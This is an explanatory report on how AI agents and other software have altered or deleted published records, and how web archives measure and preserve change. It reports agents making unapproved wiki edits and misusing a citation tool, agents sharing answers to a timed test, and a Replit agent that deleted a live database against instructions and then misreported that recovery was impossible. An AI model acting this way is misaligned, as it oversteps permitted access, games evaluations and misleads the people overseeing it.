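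Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales does not expect AI to edit articles soon. In AFP's June article *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wales said AI was not trustworthy enough to edit directly but could alert volunteers to news they might otherwise miss. His position resembles the rule that lets Adler's agent prepare proposals but not change published text.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, disclosed that it had found unapproved edits to its sites by agents it believed OpenAI had operated, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation had searched for activity by OpenAI's agents after reports of trouble elsewhere. None of the edits were on pages that general readers would see. The foundation also said that heavy traffic from the agents might have contributed to a partial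 outage in May, but it found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Some of the edits tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. A reviewer looking only for false statements in articles would have missed them. The foundation was able to publish a list of the edits months later because Wikipedia keeps its edit history, even for pages that hardly anyone visits.

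### WordPress.com leaves the decision to each site

On 20 March 2026, the day Wikipedia's editors adopted their guideline, WordPress.com announced that agents could now edit its customers' websites. PPC Land (2026) reports that thousands of users had connected AI tools since October 2025, when the service first allowed agents to read their sites, and that users had pressed for more.

WordPress.com lets site owners set the rules for agents. The company's announcement, reproduced in 365 Community's *Your AI agent can now create, edit, and manage content on WordPress.com*, describes a separate switch for each operation. An owner could, for instance, let an agent create posts but not update or delete them. New posts start as drafts, according to CMSWire. The Next Web reports that an agent must give an extra warning before it deletes a category or tag.

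| | Wikipedia's approved bots | Agents on WordPress.com |
|---|---|---|
| Who allows automated editing | The Bot Approvals Group, after a public request | The site's owner, in the settings |
| Whose authority it uses | Its own account, with a named operator | The role of the user who connected it |
| Approval of single edits | Not required after the task is approved | Requested by default at launch; owners can now turn this off |
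| Who can see the log | Any reader | People who run the site |
| Recovery | Editors can restore earlier revisions | Deleted posts stay in the trash for 30 days; deleted categories and tags are lost |

A newspaper could use these settings to enforce part of the table of defaults for Adler's agent. Switching off updates and deletions would stop the agent from overwriting a published article, but it would also stop the agent from adding a dated note, which is an update too. Because the settings control only the type of operation, a publisher that wants to allow notes while protecting the original text needs an additional check, such as an edit contract.

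The newspaper could also give the agent a separate account with the Contributor role. This would bring WordPress.com closer to Wikipedia's system, although a person would still have to publish each draft.

WordPress.com records agents' changes in the site's Activity Log. The announcement suggests that owners can read the log or ask the agent for a list of its changes. Reading the log is safer because agents often miss their own mistakes.

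The two systems also require approval at different points. Wikipedia approves a task once and then relies on the trial, the operator and other editors. At launch, WordPress.com's tools required explicit user confirmation at every step, according to Gilbane. This may be less cautious than it seems, because Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. A site owner who confirms 200 edits in an afternoon may check them less carefully than a Wikipedia operator checks a trial of 50.

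### Undetected agents and unwatched sites

TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it admitted to being an AI. Nobody knows how many agents have edited Wikipedia without disclosing that they were AIs. One editor quoted by The Wikipedian was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that would edit undetected. The known cases are therefore evidence of how the community responds after it finds an agent, but not of how many agents it misses.

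Estimates of AI-generated text give a rough idea of what reviewers may miss. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran automatic detectors on nearly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged about 5% of the new ones. The figure is old, and it doesn't separate autonomous agents from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Small changes to existing articles, which matter more for the integrity of a record, are even harder to detect because they contain so little text.

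According to a New York Times investigation that Bluerasberry and colleagues summarise, people working for Jeffrey Epstein used networks of fake accounts to slip changes past Wikipedia's administrators. An agent would make it easier to run such a network and to give each account a plausible history of harmless edits.

Most websites have far fewer people than Wikipedia to notice machine edits. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (September 2026) described how thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had also made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Outside researchers discovered those edits.

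Even if a wiki keeps every revision, bad edits can stay in place for months when nobody reads the history. Small publishers, local archives and abandoned projects are in this position and can rarely hire reviewers. They would do better to hold all automated edits as drafts, or to close the site to new edits once nobody maintains it, since both measures work without volunteers watching.

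## Reported cases of machines altering or removing published material

Anyone can look up what a bot changed on Wikipedia. But most platforms and publishers keep no public edit history, so outsiders learn that software altered something only if someone notices and complains. The reports below are easier to compare using the same questions: who authorised the change, what changed, who noticed and how long that took, whether the earlier version survived, and what repairs followed. The software ranges from image filters to AI agents. Some of it changed only what people saw, and some destroyed stored data.

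### YouTube's processing of Shorts

In the summer of 2025, people began to notice visual oddities in Shorts, YouTube's brief videos for phone screens. Wrinkles in clothes looked sharper, skin looked too smooth or too textured, and ears sometimes warped, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). Viewers quoted in The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) described "extra punchy shadows" and footage that looked "like plastic".

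On 27 June, a Reddit user posted screenshots of one video at different resolutions to argue that AI was adding and removing details. The comparison that drew wide attention came in August from Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers. He showed that the same video looked different on YouTube and Instagram, and that the YouTube version gave his face "an oil painting effect". He found similar retouching on much larger channels, including fellow musician Rick Beato's. The changes were hard to see without a second copy, which the Instagram version provided, as the resident's printout had for the swimming pool article.

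YouTube confirmed the processing about eight weeks after the Reddit post. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, called it an experiment on selected Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur videos, reduce noise and improve clarity, much as a smartphone does while recording. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that it wasn't generative AI. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) quotes the disinformation researcher Samuel Woolley, who considered this wording an attempt to obscure the use of AI, because machine learning is a branch of AI.

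YouTube has always re-encoded uploads so that they play at different resolutions, which can lose detail. Enhancement can add detail that the camera never recorded, which matters more for a video's value as evidence. Documentary magazine describes an AI-enhanced still from blurry footage of a shooting in Minneapolis that led some people to believe the victim's phone was a gun. The reported changes to Shorts were far milder, but viewers had no way of knowing which details in a face were real.

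InterPARES would accept a re-encoded video as authentic if its message was unaltered. An interview clip with slightly smoother skin might well pass that test, but the videos of an artist called Mr. Bravo would not. He runs his footage through a video recorder to give it the grainy, washed-out look of the 1980s, and he complained that YouTube's filter had made it look completely different. Software that treats grain as noise can't distinguish grain that was added deliberately.

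The creators objected mainly to the lack of consent. Shull feared that his audience would think he was using AI or cutting corners. Koskie (2025) points out in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* that viewers didn't know about the processing either. Ritchie's comparison with smartphones leaves out that a phone enhances a picture before its owner sees it, whereas YouTube altered work that creators had already approved and uploaded, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. Although YouTube could change the videos, it had no authority over what appeared under the creators' names, whatever their moral rights.

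On 26 August, Ritchie promised an opt-out. YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* now describes a setting that lets creators refuse visual enhancements for a whole channel. The setting applies only to future uploads, so it can't undo the processing of older videos. YouTube also leaves creators to find the setting themselves instead of asking them before it applies the enhancements.

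YouTube handled a later feature better. The feature uses AI to raise the resolution of old or low-quality videos, and YouTube promised in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* to keep the original files, label the enhanced version and let viewers watch the original resolution. The help page doesn't describe a similar option for viewers who want to see a video without changes to its brightness, colour or sharpness. Ritchie's statement about the 2025 experiment suggests that YouTube altered the copies it streamed, but he didn't say whether it had kept the uploads. Creators who had kept their own files could at least compare them with the streamed versions.

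### Headlines that Google rewrote

Google Discover is a personalised feed of stories in Google's smartphone app. Late in 2025, journalists found that it was showing their articles under headlines written by AI. The technology site Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect the Steam Machine, a new gaming computer, to be as cheap as a console. Android Authority reported that Google's headline for the article was "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article didn't reveal a price.

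The Decoder gives a subtler example. A report that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a German retailer became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". The shortened version isn't exactly false, but omitting the retailer and the country makes the claim much broader.

Google didn't change the publishers' own pages, so anyone who opened an article would see the original headline. But many people only skim a feed, and they could easily blame the publisher for a bad headline. According to MobileSyrup (2025), a label mentioning AI appeared only after a reader pressed "See more", and it didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both.

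Google at first called its AI headlines a small experiment for some users. Early in 2026 it confirmed that it would keep using them for certain stories, without involving the stories' writers, Android Authority reported. Columbia Journalism Review cites "US reverses foreign drone ban" as a later headline that was plainly wrong. By March, journalists had also found rewritten headlines in Google Search. Google said a language model had produced one of them from text on the article's page. The company said it had no plans to introduce that feature generally but intended to run similar experiments.

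An authority limit on a newspaper's server would not have prevented Google from displaying different headlines, because nothing on the server changed. For the same reason, the newspaper's log would not have recorded them. A web archive's capture of the article would contain the publisher's headline, and every reader's feed is different, so proving what Google displayed would probably require a screenshot. Only Google can keep a full log of these headlines.

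### The dispute over the *Journal of Human Evolution*

In autumn 2023, the editors of the *Journal of Human Evolution* began to see errors in article proofs, the typeset versions that authors check before publication. Names of people, places and geological epochs had lost their capital letters, and species names had lost their italics. The editors had already formatted these papers correctly, so they could compare the proofs with the accepted manuscripts.

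The complaint became public on 26 December 2024, when both editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Human Evolution* and all but one of its associate editors resigned. They said in a statement that the journal's publisher, Elsevier, had begun using AI in production without telling them. In *A sad end for the Journal of Human Evolution*, Hawks quotes a footnote to the statement in which the editors complained that correcting AI errors took "extensive author and editor oversight". Retraction Watch (2024) reported that they also had other grievances, including the loss of their copy editor.

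*Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes an Elsevier spokesperson as stating, "We do not use AI in our production processes." The spokesperson attributed errors in the journal to a trial of a new production workflow. Elsevier had returned to the old workflow in 2024.

In Science Friday's *Why Editors At Scientific Journals Are Resigning En Masse* (2025), Andrea Taylor, one of the editors-in-chief who resigned, recalled a video meeting in autumn 2023 at which Elsevier told her and her co-editor that the errors were somehow related to AI software it was trying to train. She accepted that they might have been misinformed. Clément Zanolli, another former editor-in-chief, also said that Elsevier had blamed AI software in 2023, according to the blog NeuroDojo (2024), which summarised a report in *Science*. In its statement to *Science*,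 Elsevier described a new production system but did not repeat the denial.

It remains unclear whether AI was involved. A log of the software used on each proof would have shown this. Both sides agree that a change in production caused the errors and that Elsevier fixed the problem, which took about six months by Taylor's account. Taylor considers the cause less important than the lack of any check before the proofs reached authors. Because the errors were in proofs, authors and editors could still correct them before publication, so the case is weaker evidence of damage to published records than some of the coverage implied.

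### The Defense Department's missing pages

On 26 February 2025, the US Defense Department ordered its staff to remove all news articles, photos and videos that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Stars and Stripes (2025). By the morning of 19 March, an article about the baseball player Jackie Robinson's army service had disappeared. Its address redirected to a new one with "dei" added in front, which showed the message "Page Not Found", according to CBS News' *Pentagon removes, then restores webpage on Jackie Robinson's military career*.

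ABC News' *Defense Department webpage on Jackie Robinson's military service suddenly missing* used an Internet Archive capture to establish what the page had contained, including the story of how Robinson refused to move to the back of an army bus in 1944 and was court-martialed and acquitted. The page was back by that afternoon and seemed identical to the original, according to ABC7's *DOD says it 'mistakenly removed' Jackie Robinson, other content from website*.

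Officials disagreed about how the mistake happened. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, blamed "the realities of AI tools and other software", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon DEI removal efforts marred by ‘incorrectly’ flagged content*. An official who spoke to ABC blamed the search terms staff had used. In OutKick's *Jackie Robinson Web Page Purge Due To Human Error*, an anonymous official said employees had about a week to examine thousands of documents and flagged the wrong ones in the rush.

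These accounts could all be partly true, since people in a hurry may well rely on a keyword search or an AI tool. But Parnell didn't name the tool or explain what it did, so the case is poor evidence about AI. It is better evidence about instructions, because the department's leaders authorised the removal of a whole category of content and left others to decide which pages belonged to it. If someone with authority had needed to approve an exact list, as Ruth Adler does for her link notes, they might have spotted Robinson's name, provided they had time to read the list.

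Even a careful list would not have solved every problem. A Defense Department official told the American Homefront Project (2025) that some commanders and agency directors were going too far. The official wondered whether they agreed with the policy, feared retaliation for doing too little, or hoped to embarrass their superiors into backing down.

It's also unclear how much of the material survived. *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content*, an article by Lopez on a military website, quotes Parnell as saying that the department had acted to "identify and archive" the content. Staff took some of it out of public view for further review, without necessarily deleting it. But officials warned that many wrongly tagged posts might be gone forever, according to MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025).

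The same report describes the department restoring "a handful" of posts as their removals became known. Some pages about the Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black military pilots, were still missing on 22 March, even though the administration had said the group's history was protected. The Associated Press counted 26,000 images that staff had flagged or removed. With a complete log, the department could have reviewed every removal, including those no journalist had asked about.

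### Agents that deleted stored data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. That instruction was only text in a conversation, and no control outside the agent stopped the deletion.

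The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed, so recovery instructions should come from people who have tested the process. News reports also repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model produced that explanation after the deletion, and it isn't evidence of the cause.

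Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is an authority limit, unlike Lemkin's instruction. Replit's *Data recovery* now lets users restore a live database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan. That is enough time to recover a missing database, which someone will notice within hours, but it is of little use to a library that discovers a wrong catalogue date two months later.

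Similar reports have continued. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Three other news reports describe similar losses:

- An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.
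- In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes.
- A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The unreleased television season, the professor's working notes and Lemkin's database were not published records. But news sites and library catalogues also run on databases, and an agent with the same access could delete one just as quickly. The clearest evidence of agents changing pages the public could read still comes from TomWikiAssist and the other agents that edited wikis without permission.

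### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who authorised it | What changed | Software | Who noticed | Earlier version | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | YouTube, without asking creators | The copies that viewers watched | Automatic image processing | Viewers and creators; YouTube confirmed it after about eight weeks | Creators' own files and copies on other sites | Opt-out for future uploads |
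| Google headlines | Google, without asking publishers | Headlines in Google's products | Language model | Journalists | Intact on publishers' pages | None in Discover; Google kept the feature |
| *Journal of Human Evolution* | Elsevier, without telling the editors, by their account | Article proofs | New production workflow; AI disputed | Editors, in the proofs | Accepted manuscripts | Old workflow restored after about six months |
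| Defense Department | Department leaders | Public access to pages; some pages possibly deleted | Search terms, AI tools or neither; officials disagree | Journalists and the public, within weeks | Web archive captures; official copies uncertain | Some pages restored |
| Replit | Nobody; the user had forbidden it | A live database | AI agent | The user | Recoverable | Data recovered; new limits on agents |

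Only the Replit case definitely involved an agent that chose its own actions. Google's language model wrote headlines but didn't choose what to do with them, and YouTube's filter processed every video it received in the same way. A company can stop a change in display by switching off the software that causes it, but it can recover deleted data only if a copy exists.

In four of the five cases, an organisation had approved the process that caused the problem. Better access controls would have stopped Replit's agent but not YouTube or Google, which were using their own systems as they intended. Creators and publishers needed a say in the decision, and readers needed a visible label.

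### Why reports don't reveal how often this happens

People noticed the changes in these cases because they had an earlier version to compare with or found that something had vanished. Shull had his video on Instagram, the journalists knew their own headlines, and the journal's editors had the accepted manuscripts. Robinson is famous, and his missing page produced an error message. If an agent changed a date in a 1987 article about a parish council, there would be no error message, and the reporter who would have recognised the mistake might be dead.

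Reports depend on someone noticing the change, so they favour deletions over small edits, and famous people over obscure ones. They also can't be used to calculate how often silent changes happen, because the share that people notice is unknown. Suppose the press reports 20 in a year. The true number would be 25 if people notice 80% of them, but 2,000 if they notice 1%.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Even a complete list of known cases would leave out the undetected ones. To calculate how risky a task is, researchers would also need a count of all the tasks that agents completed without harm.

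Public collections of incidents also depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database includes The Atlantic's article on YouTube among its reports. Errors in press coverage can pass into such collections, and Mallett's article wrongly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Its entry on Google Search, *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2026), has an AI-written summary that describes the spread of misinformation as a possibility, while the explanation below it treats the harm as having already happened.

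A rise in reported cases could mean that there are more incidents or just that people are noticing more of them. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, said it was unclear which explained the growing number of mass resignations at journals. The same uncertainty applies to AI agents, which attract far more press attention than they did in 2024. To estimate how often published pages change, researchers would have to choose pages without knowing whether anyone had altered them, then compare each one with an earlier copy.

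## Measurements of how web pages and web archives change

Researchers began measuring how web pages change long before AI agents could edit them. Many started from links, because a link shows which page somebody relied on and roughly when.

### Content drift and link loss

A link to a web page can fail in two ways. In link rot, the address stops working and the reader gets an error message. In content drift, the address still works but the page no longer shows what the author cited, and the reader gets no warning.

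*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) measured drift in 1,059,742 links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012. The links led to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs. To find out what each page contained when the article came out, the researchers searched 19 web archives for the last capture before publication and the first one after it. If both captures had the same text, the page probably had that text on the day of publication.

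Researchers found matching archive captures for 313,591 links, about 30% of those they studied. When they tried to open those pages on the live web in August 2015, about 21% returned nothing. They could compare 241,091 of the remaining pages with the captures, and only 23.65% of these still had the same text. One observatory's home page had changed completely in about three months, while a table on a University of Hawaii site was identical after 19 years.

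More than three-quarters of pages had drifted, counting trivial changes such as a new menu. But the sample favoured stable pages, since a page that changed around the publication date couldn't have matching captures.

Jones and colleagues also averaged four standard measures to score how similar the old and new texts were. Such a score reveals little about meaning. In their own example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" score 91.8 out of 100, while "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" score 77.5. In a long article about a swimming pool, changing £4.2 million to £3.8 million would hardly affect the score.

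*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) sampled pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and checked whether they still opened. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were no longer accessible. The figure for the whole period was 25%, according to ISSN's 2024 summary of the study, which has the same title. The study found at least one broken link on 23% of news pages and at least one dead reference link on 54% of Wikipedia pages. It tested only whether a page still existed, so it counted pages with altered text as surviving.

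### Pages that load without their content

Newer work suggests that automatic checks can greatly overstate drift. Web servers send a status code with each page, and the code 200 means that the request succeeded. But many servers also send this code with an error message, an advertisement for an expired address or a test of whether the visitor is human. A program that relies on this code will compare the old article with the error message and count the article as rewritten.

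*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) measured this effect on 6,156 pairs of a claim and a web source that an AI system had cited for it. It looked for sources that still loaded but no longer supported the claim. When the researchers relied on the status code, 21.9% of sources seemed to have drifted in this way. The figure fell to 5.8% after they excluded pages without real content. Of the 274 apparent cases, 96 were error messages or substitute pages, 73 were blocks or tests to check that the visitor was human, and 48 were empty or incomplete pages. The lower figure is fairly uncertain because it is based on only the 57 remaining cases.

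Some of the drifted pages in the 2016 study may have been disguised errors too. But the two results differ mainly because Jones and colleagues counted any change in the text, while the newer study counted only changes that undermined a particular claim.

Archives also miss many pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) analysed 15 crawls of German university websites, made about every six months between 2013 and 2021. (In a crawl, a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds.) It distinguished pages that had disappeared from pages the crawler had missed by examining how the overlap between crawls shrank over time. About 27% of addresses turned over each year, and a crawl captured on average only 46% of the pages it could have reached. Even a well-run archive may therefore lack the page a reader needs.

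### Silent changes to datasets and papers

People were changing published records without notice before they had AI agents to do it. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) found substantial alterations in 114 of 232 US federal datasets, according to the extract in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data. Only 15 of those 114 had a log entry or other sign of the change. In 106 of the altered datasets, someone had replaced the word "gender" with "sex".

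One of these datasets, from the Department of Veterans Affairs, covered veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Journalist's Resource reports that the dataset was unchanged from its publication in 2022 until March 2025, when someone renamed a column and edited the title and description to match. The dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May. Renaming a column doesn't change the numbers, but it can misstate what a survey asked.

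The agencies did not explain the changes. Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that the agencies could have made them to comply with a presidential directive against "gender ideology". Many datasets had no archived copy to compare with, so the 49% may not apply to federal data in general.

Scientific publishers have made silent changes too. René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud university medical center in the Netherlands, noticed that a journal had changed a paper without telling readers. The journal published a formal correction only after he complained, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues then collected 131 papers that publishers had altered without a correction note or any other sign of the change (*The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, 2024), and later added another 32 (*Stealth corrections are still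 a threat to scientific integrity*, 2026).

The new cases show what people change when they don't expect anyone to look:

| What changed | New cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The record of the editorial process | 19 | The publisher MDPI moved 16 papers out of special issues whose editors were also among the authors |
| Figures, data or text | 8 | Elsevier replaced images in three papers, which it retracted 4 to 12 months after someone noticed |
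| Ethics, funding and other additional information | 4 | The Association for Computing Machinery removed references from introductions to conference proceedings |
| Authors' details | 1 | One paper from Oxford University Press |

More than half of the changes did not alter the research itself. MDPI's decision to move papers still mattered, because a directory of open-access journals can remove a journal if special-issue editors co-write too many of the papers in their own issues. MDPI disputed that moving a paper this way was a stealth correction. Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases of such moves at MDPI.

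Some silent changes removed evidence of AI use. *Academ-AI* (2024) describes papers that contained "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which the authors had presumably copied along with the chatbot's answer. In one paper, the phrase disappeared between July and September 2023 without a correction. In another, a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading replaced the phrase and later disappeared too.

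These 163 papers are a baseline for the kinds of silent alteration that people make, but not for how often they make them. Aquarius and colleagues found the papers through their own reading, tips and searches of a site where researchers comment on papers, and they assume they found only a small minority of such cases. They recommend that publishers' systems log every change publicly.

### Separating AI rewrites from other changes

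None of these figures estimates how many existing pages AI has rewritten. Jones and colleagues collected their data in 2015, Chapekis and colleagues measured whether pages had disappeared, and the newer study of cited sources did not examine who or what had changed a page.

Estimates of newly written AI text don't measure how often AI agents alter text that is already published. Creston Brooks and colleagues' figure of about 5%, for example, covers new Wikipedia articles from August 2024. A newspaper could let an agent alter thousands of its articles from the 1990s without publishing any new AI-written ones, or the reverse.

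Comparing dated copies of a page would show what changed, but not whether AI made the change. An AI detector might recognise a rewritten paragraph, but to find out who deleted a sentence or changed a date, researchers would need the publisher's log of which account made the edit.

### How a web archive rebuilds a page

The comparisons above rely on archived captures, which do not always record a page at a single moment. A web page consists of a main file and many separate parts, such as images, style sheets that control the layout, and scripts, which are small programs that run in the reader's browser. One archived NASA page on carbon dioxide has 201 images, 19 script files and three style sheets. The archive's crawler stores each part separately, often at a different time.

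When a reader opens a capture, replay software reassembles the page. It takes the main file from storage, adds a banner with the capture date, and rewrites the links so that the browser fetches the other parts from the archive. If the archive has no copy of an image from that exact moment, the software uses the nearest one in time, which could be a few seconds or several years away. The page's scripts then run again and may add or remove material.

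An archived page can look different from one visit to the next even when its stored files haven't changed. For example, an archived home page of the US Fish and Wildlife Service contains a script that picks one of three banner pictures at random. Aturban, Klein and colleagues opened it three times over six months and saw a different picture each time (*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, 2023).

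They also found that opening a capture can alter the archive. One page was missing an image when they first requested it. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, and the next day the page included it. In a more serious case, they requested a church website's page from August 2008 and received it, but about six weeks later the same request led to a 2009 capture with different content. Anyone who relies on a capture should check the date of the page that appears and the dates of any images that matter.

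### Why repeated hashes differ

Aturban and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use hashes to check that an archive had not changed its captures. They selected 16,627 captures from 17 public archives and downloaded each one 39 times over about 14 months. Each time, they computed a single hash from the page and its parts, excluding banners and other material they expected to change.

Hashing did not work reliably for replayed pages. Only 11.55% of captures gave the same hash in all 39 downloads. The other 88.45% gave at least two different hashes, and 16% gave a different one every time. For about 40%, the hash had changed by the second download, two days after the first.

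The most common cause was a change in the set of parts, as with the random banner pictures. Other causes included timeouts, updates to the replay software, and a security service that disguised e-mail addresses in a new way each time. The WebCitation archive saved few scripts, which gave it the highest share of captures with a constant hash (37%) but also meant that it reproduced many pages poorly.

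A change in a replayed page's hash is weak evidence of tampering. An archive can still hash its stored files, as the Internet Archive does, but outsiders generally can't download those files to repeat the check.

*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing a list of hashes for each capture and storing the list in several independent archives, which would provide outside evidence of its contents, much as they can for a hash chain. Aturban and colleagues point out that these lists can verify the individual parts of a page but can't show that a particular combination of parts ever appeared together on a reader's screen.

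Outsiders can also exploit the way archives rebuild pages. Aturban and colleagues summarise several weaknesses that Lerner and colleagues found in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in 2017. Some archived pages still loaded parts from the live web, so whoever controlled those parts could change what readers of the capture saw. Others lacked a part the archive had never saved, and the owner of its original address could supply a misleading one years later. In both cases, the page's main file in the archive stayed the same.

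The Internet Archive responded by restricting where a replayed page may load material from, but Aturban and colleagues warn that live material can still get in. An attacker could use these weaknesses to falsify a capture, but their existence doesn't show that anyone has done so.

### What archive.today's operator changed

The archive.today case involved an insider. The site, also known as archive.is, saves pages at users' request, and its operator has used several aliases to stay anonymous. In 2023, a blog post examined how the site worked and who might run it.

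Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that archive.today began using its visitors' browsers in January 2026 to flood the blog with requests in an attempt to overwhelm it. On 7 February, Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the site. Many editors wanted to keep the links because some sources survived nowhere else.

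On 18 February, editors found that the operator had also altered archived pages. In some captures, the blogger's name had replaced one of the operator's aliases. Captures of some social media pages show the name of the account that archive.today used to view them, and the blogger's name had replaced that name too. A reader who trusted these captures would have attributed the operator's comments or accounts to the blogger.

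People saved copies of the altered captures in Megalodon, a separate web archive. Archive.today later restored at least one capture to what seems to be its original text, but the copies in Megalodon still showed the false version. Without those copies, editors would have had only screenshots and their own accounts as evidence of the alteration.

Wikipedia's editors closed the discussion on 20 February. They agreed to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links. By one estimate, about 15% of them had no replacement. The French Wikipedia also blocked the site, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion.

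One editor objected that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of altered captures, and that one unusual dispute was not evidence that the rest of the archive was unreliable. Nobody has shown that the operator altered captures unrelated to the feud, but readers couldn't check those captures, and the operator had shown a willingness to alter others.

A human operator made these changes, and there is no evidence that AI was involved. The case shows that one custodian with unchecked write access can alter records that hundreds of thousands of citations depend on. InterPARES requires a trusted custodian to have no reason to alter the records, but this operator had a personal grudge. An AI agent with the same access could replace a name across an archive just as easily, either by mistake or because it was given a bad instruction.

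Monitoring hashes would not have helped much, because it would have raised more than a thousand false alarms. Aturban and colleagues had tested 1,396 captures from archive.is, and 1,379 of them gave more than one hash. One harmless cause was that the site referred to itself by different web addresses at different times.

### Blocks on the Internet Archive

Independent copies exposed the changes at archive.today, but many publishers now make such copies harder to obtain by blocking the Internet Archive. They fear AI companies will use its captures to train models on their articles without paying.

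USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper publisher, added two of the Internet Archive's crawlers to its sites' lists of unwelcome programs in 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites, including the New York Times, were refusing the archive's crawler. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access, including titles owned by McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*). Reddit had already blocked the Wayback Machine in 2025.

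These counts are of websites, so they don't show how many articles the archive has failed to capture. Blocks also differ in what they prevent. Refusing a crawler limits new captures, but the Wayback Machine also lists the *Des Moines Register* as excluded, so readers can't use it to look up the paper's older pages either. The Guardian took a milder approach and worked with the archive to limit access.

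Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, called the archive "collateral damage" in the dispute between publishers and AI companies, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. He considers the publishers' reason unfounded because the archive already limits bulk downloads. Robert Hahn of the Guardian was more worried about the archive's API, which he saw as an obvious place for AI companies to extract articles. He called the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" in an interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

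Frequent captures can show when a page changed. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* used 879 captures of a vaccine-safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to identify four versions and date the three changes between them. If a local newspaper blocks the archive and its AI agent then alters an old article, a reader may find no outside copy from the months around the edit, leaving the newspaper with the only evidence of what the article used to say.

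A publisher that wants to keep its articles away from AI companies could instead deposit dated copies with a national library, on the condition that nobody trains AI models on them. The library would need the full text, not just hashes.

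## How courts and statutes treat web pages and electronic archives as proof

For more than twenty years, courts have been deciding what old web pages contained, often in disputes over contracts, trademarks or fraud. One party offers a printout, a screenshot or an archive's capture, and the other objects that it isn't a faithful copy. US federal courts settle these objections case by case under a low standard. EU law gives special status to documents kept by certain archiving services.

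### What a party must show in a US federal court

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party claims it is. The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable juror could believe that claim. The jury then decides how much the item proves.

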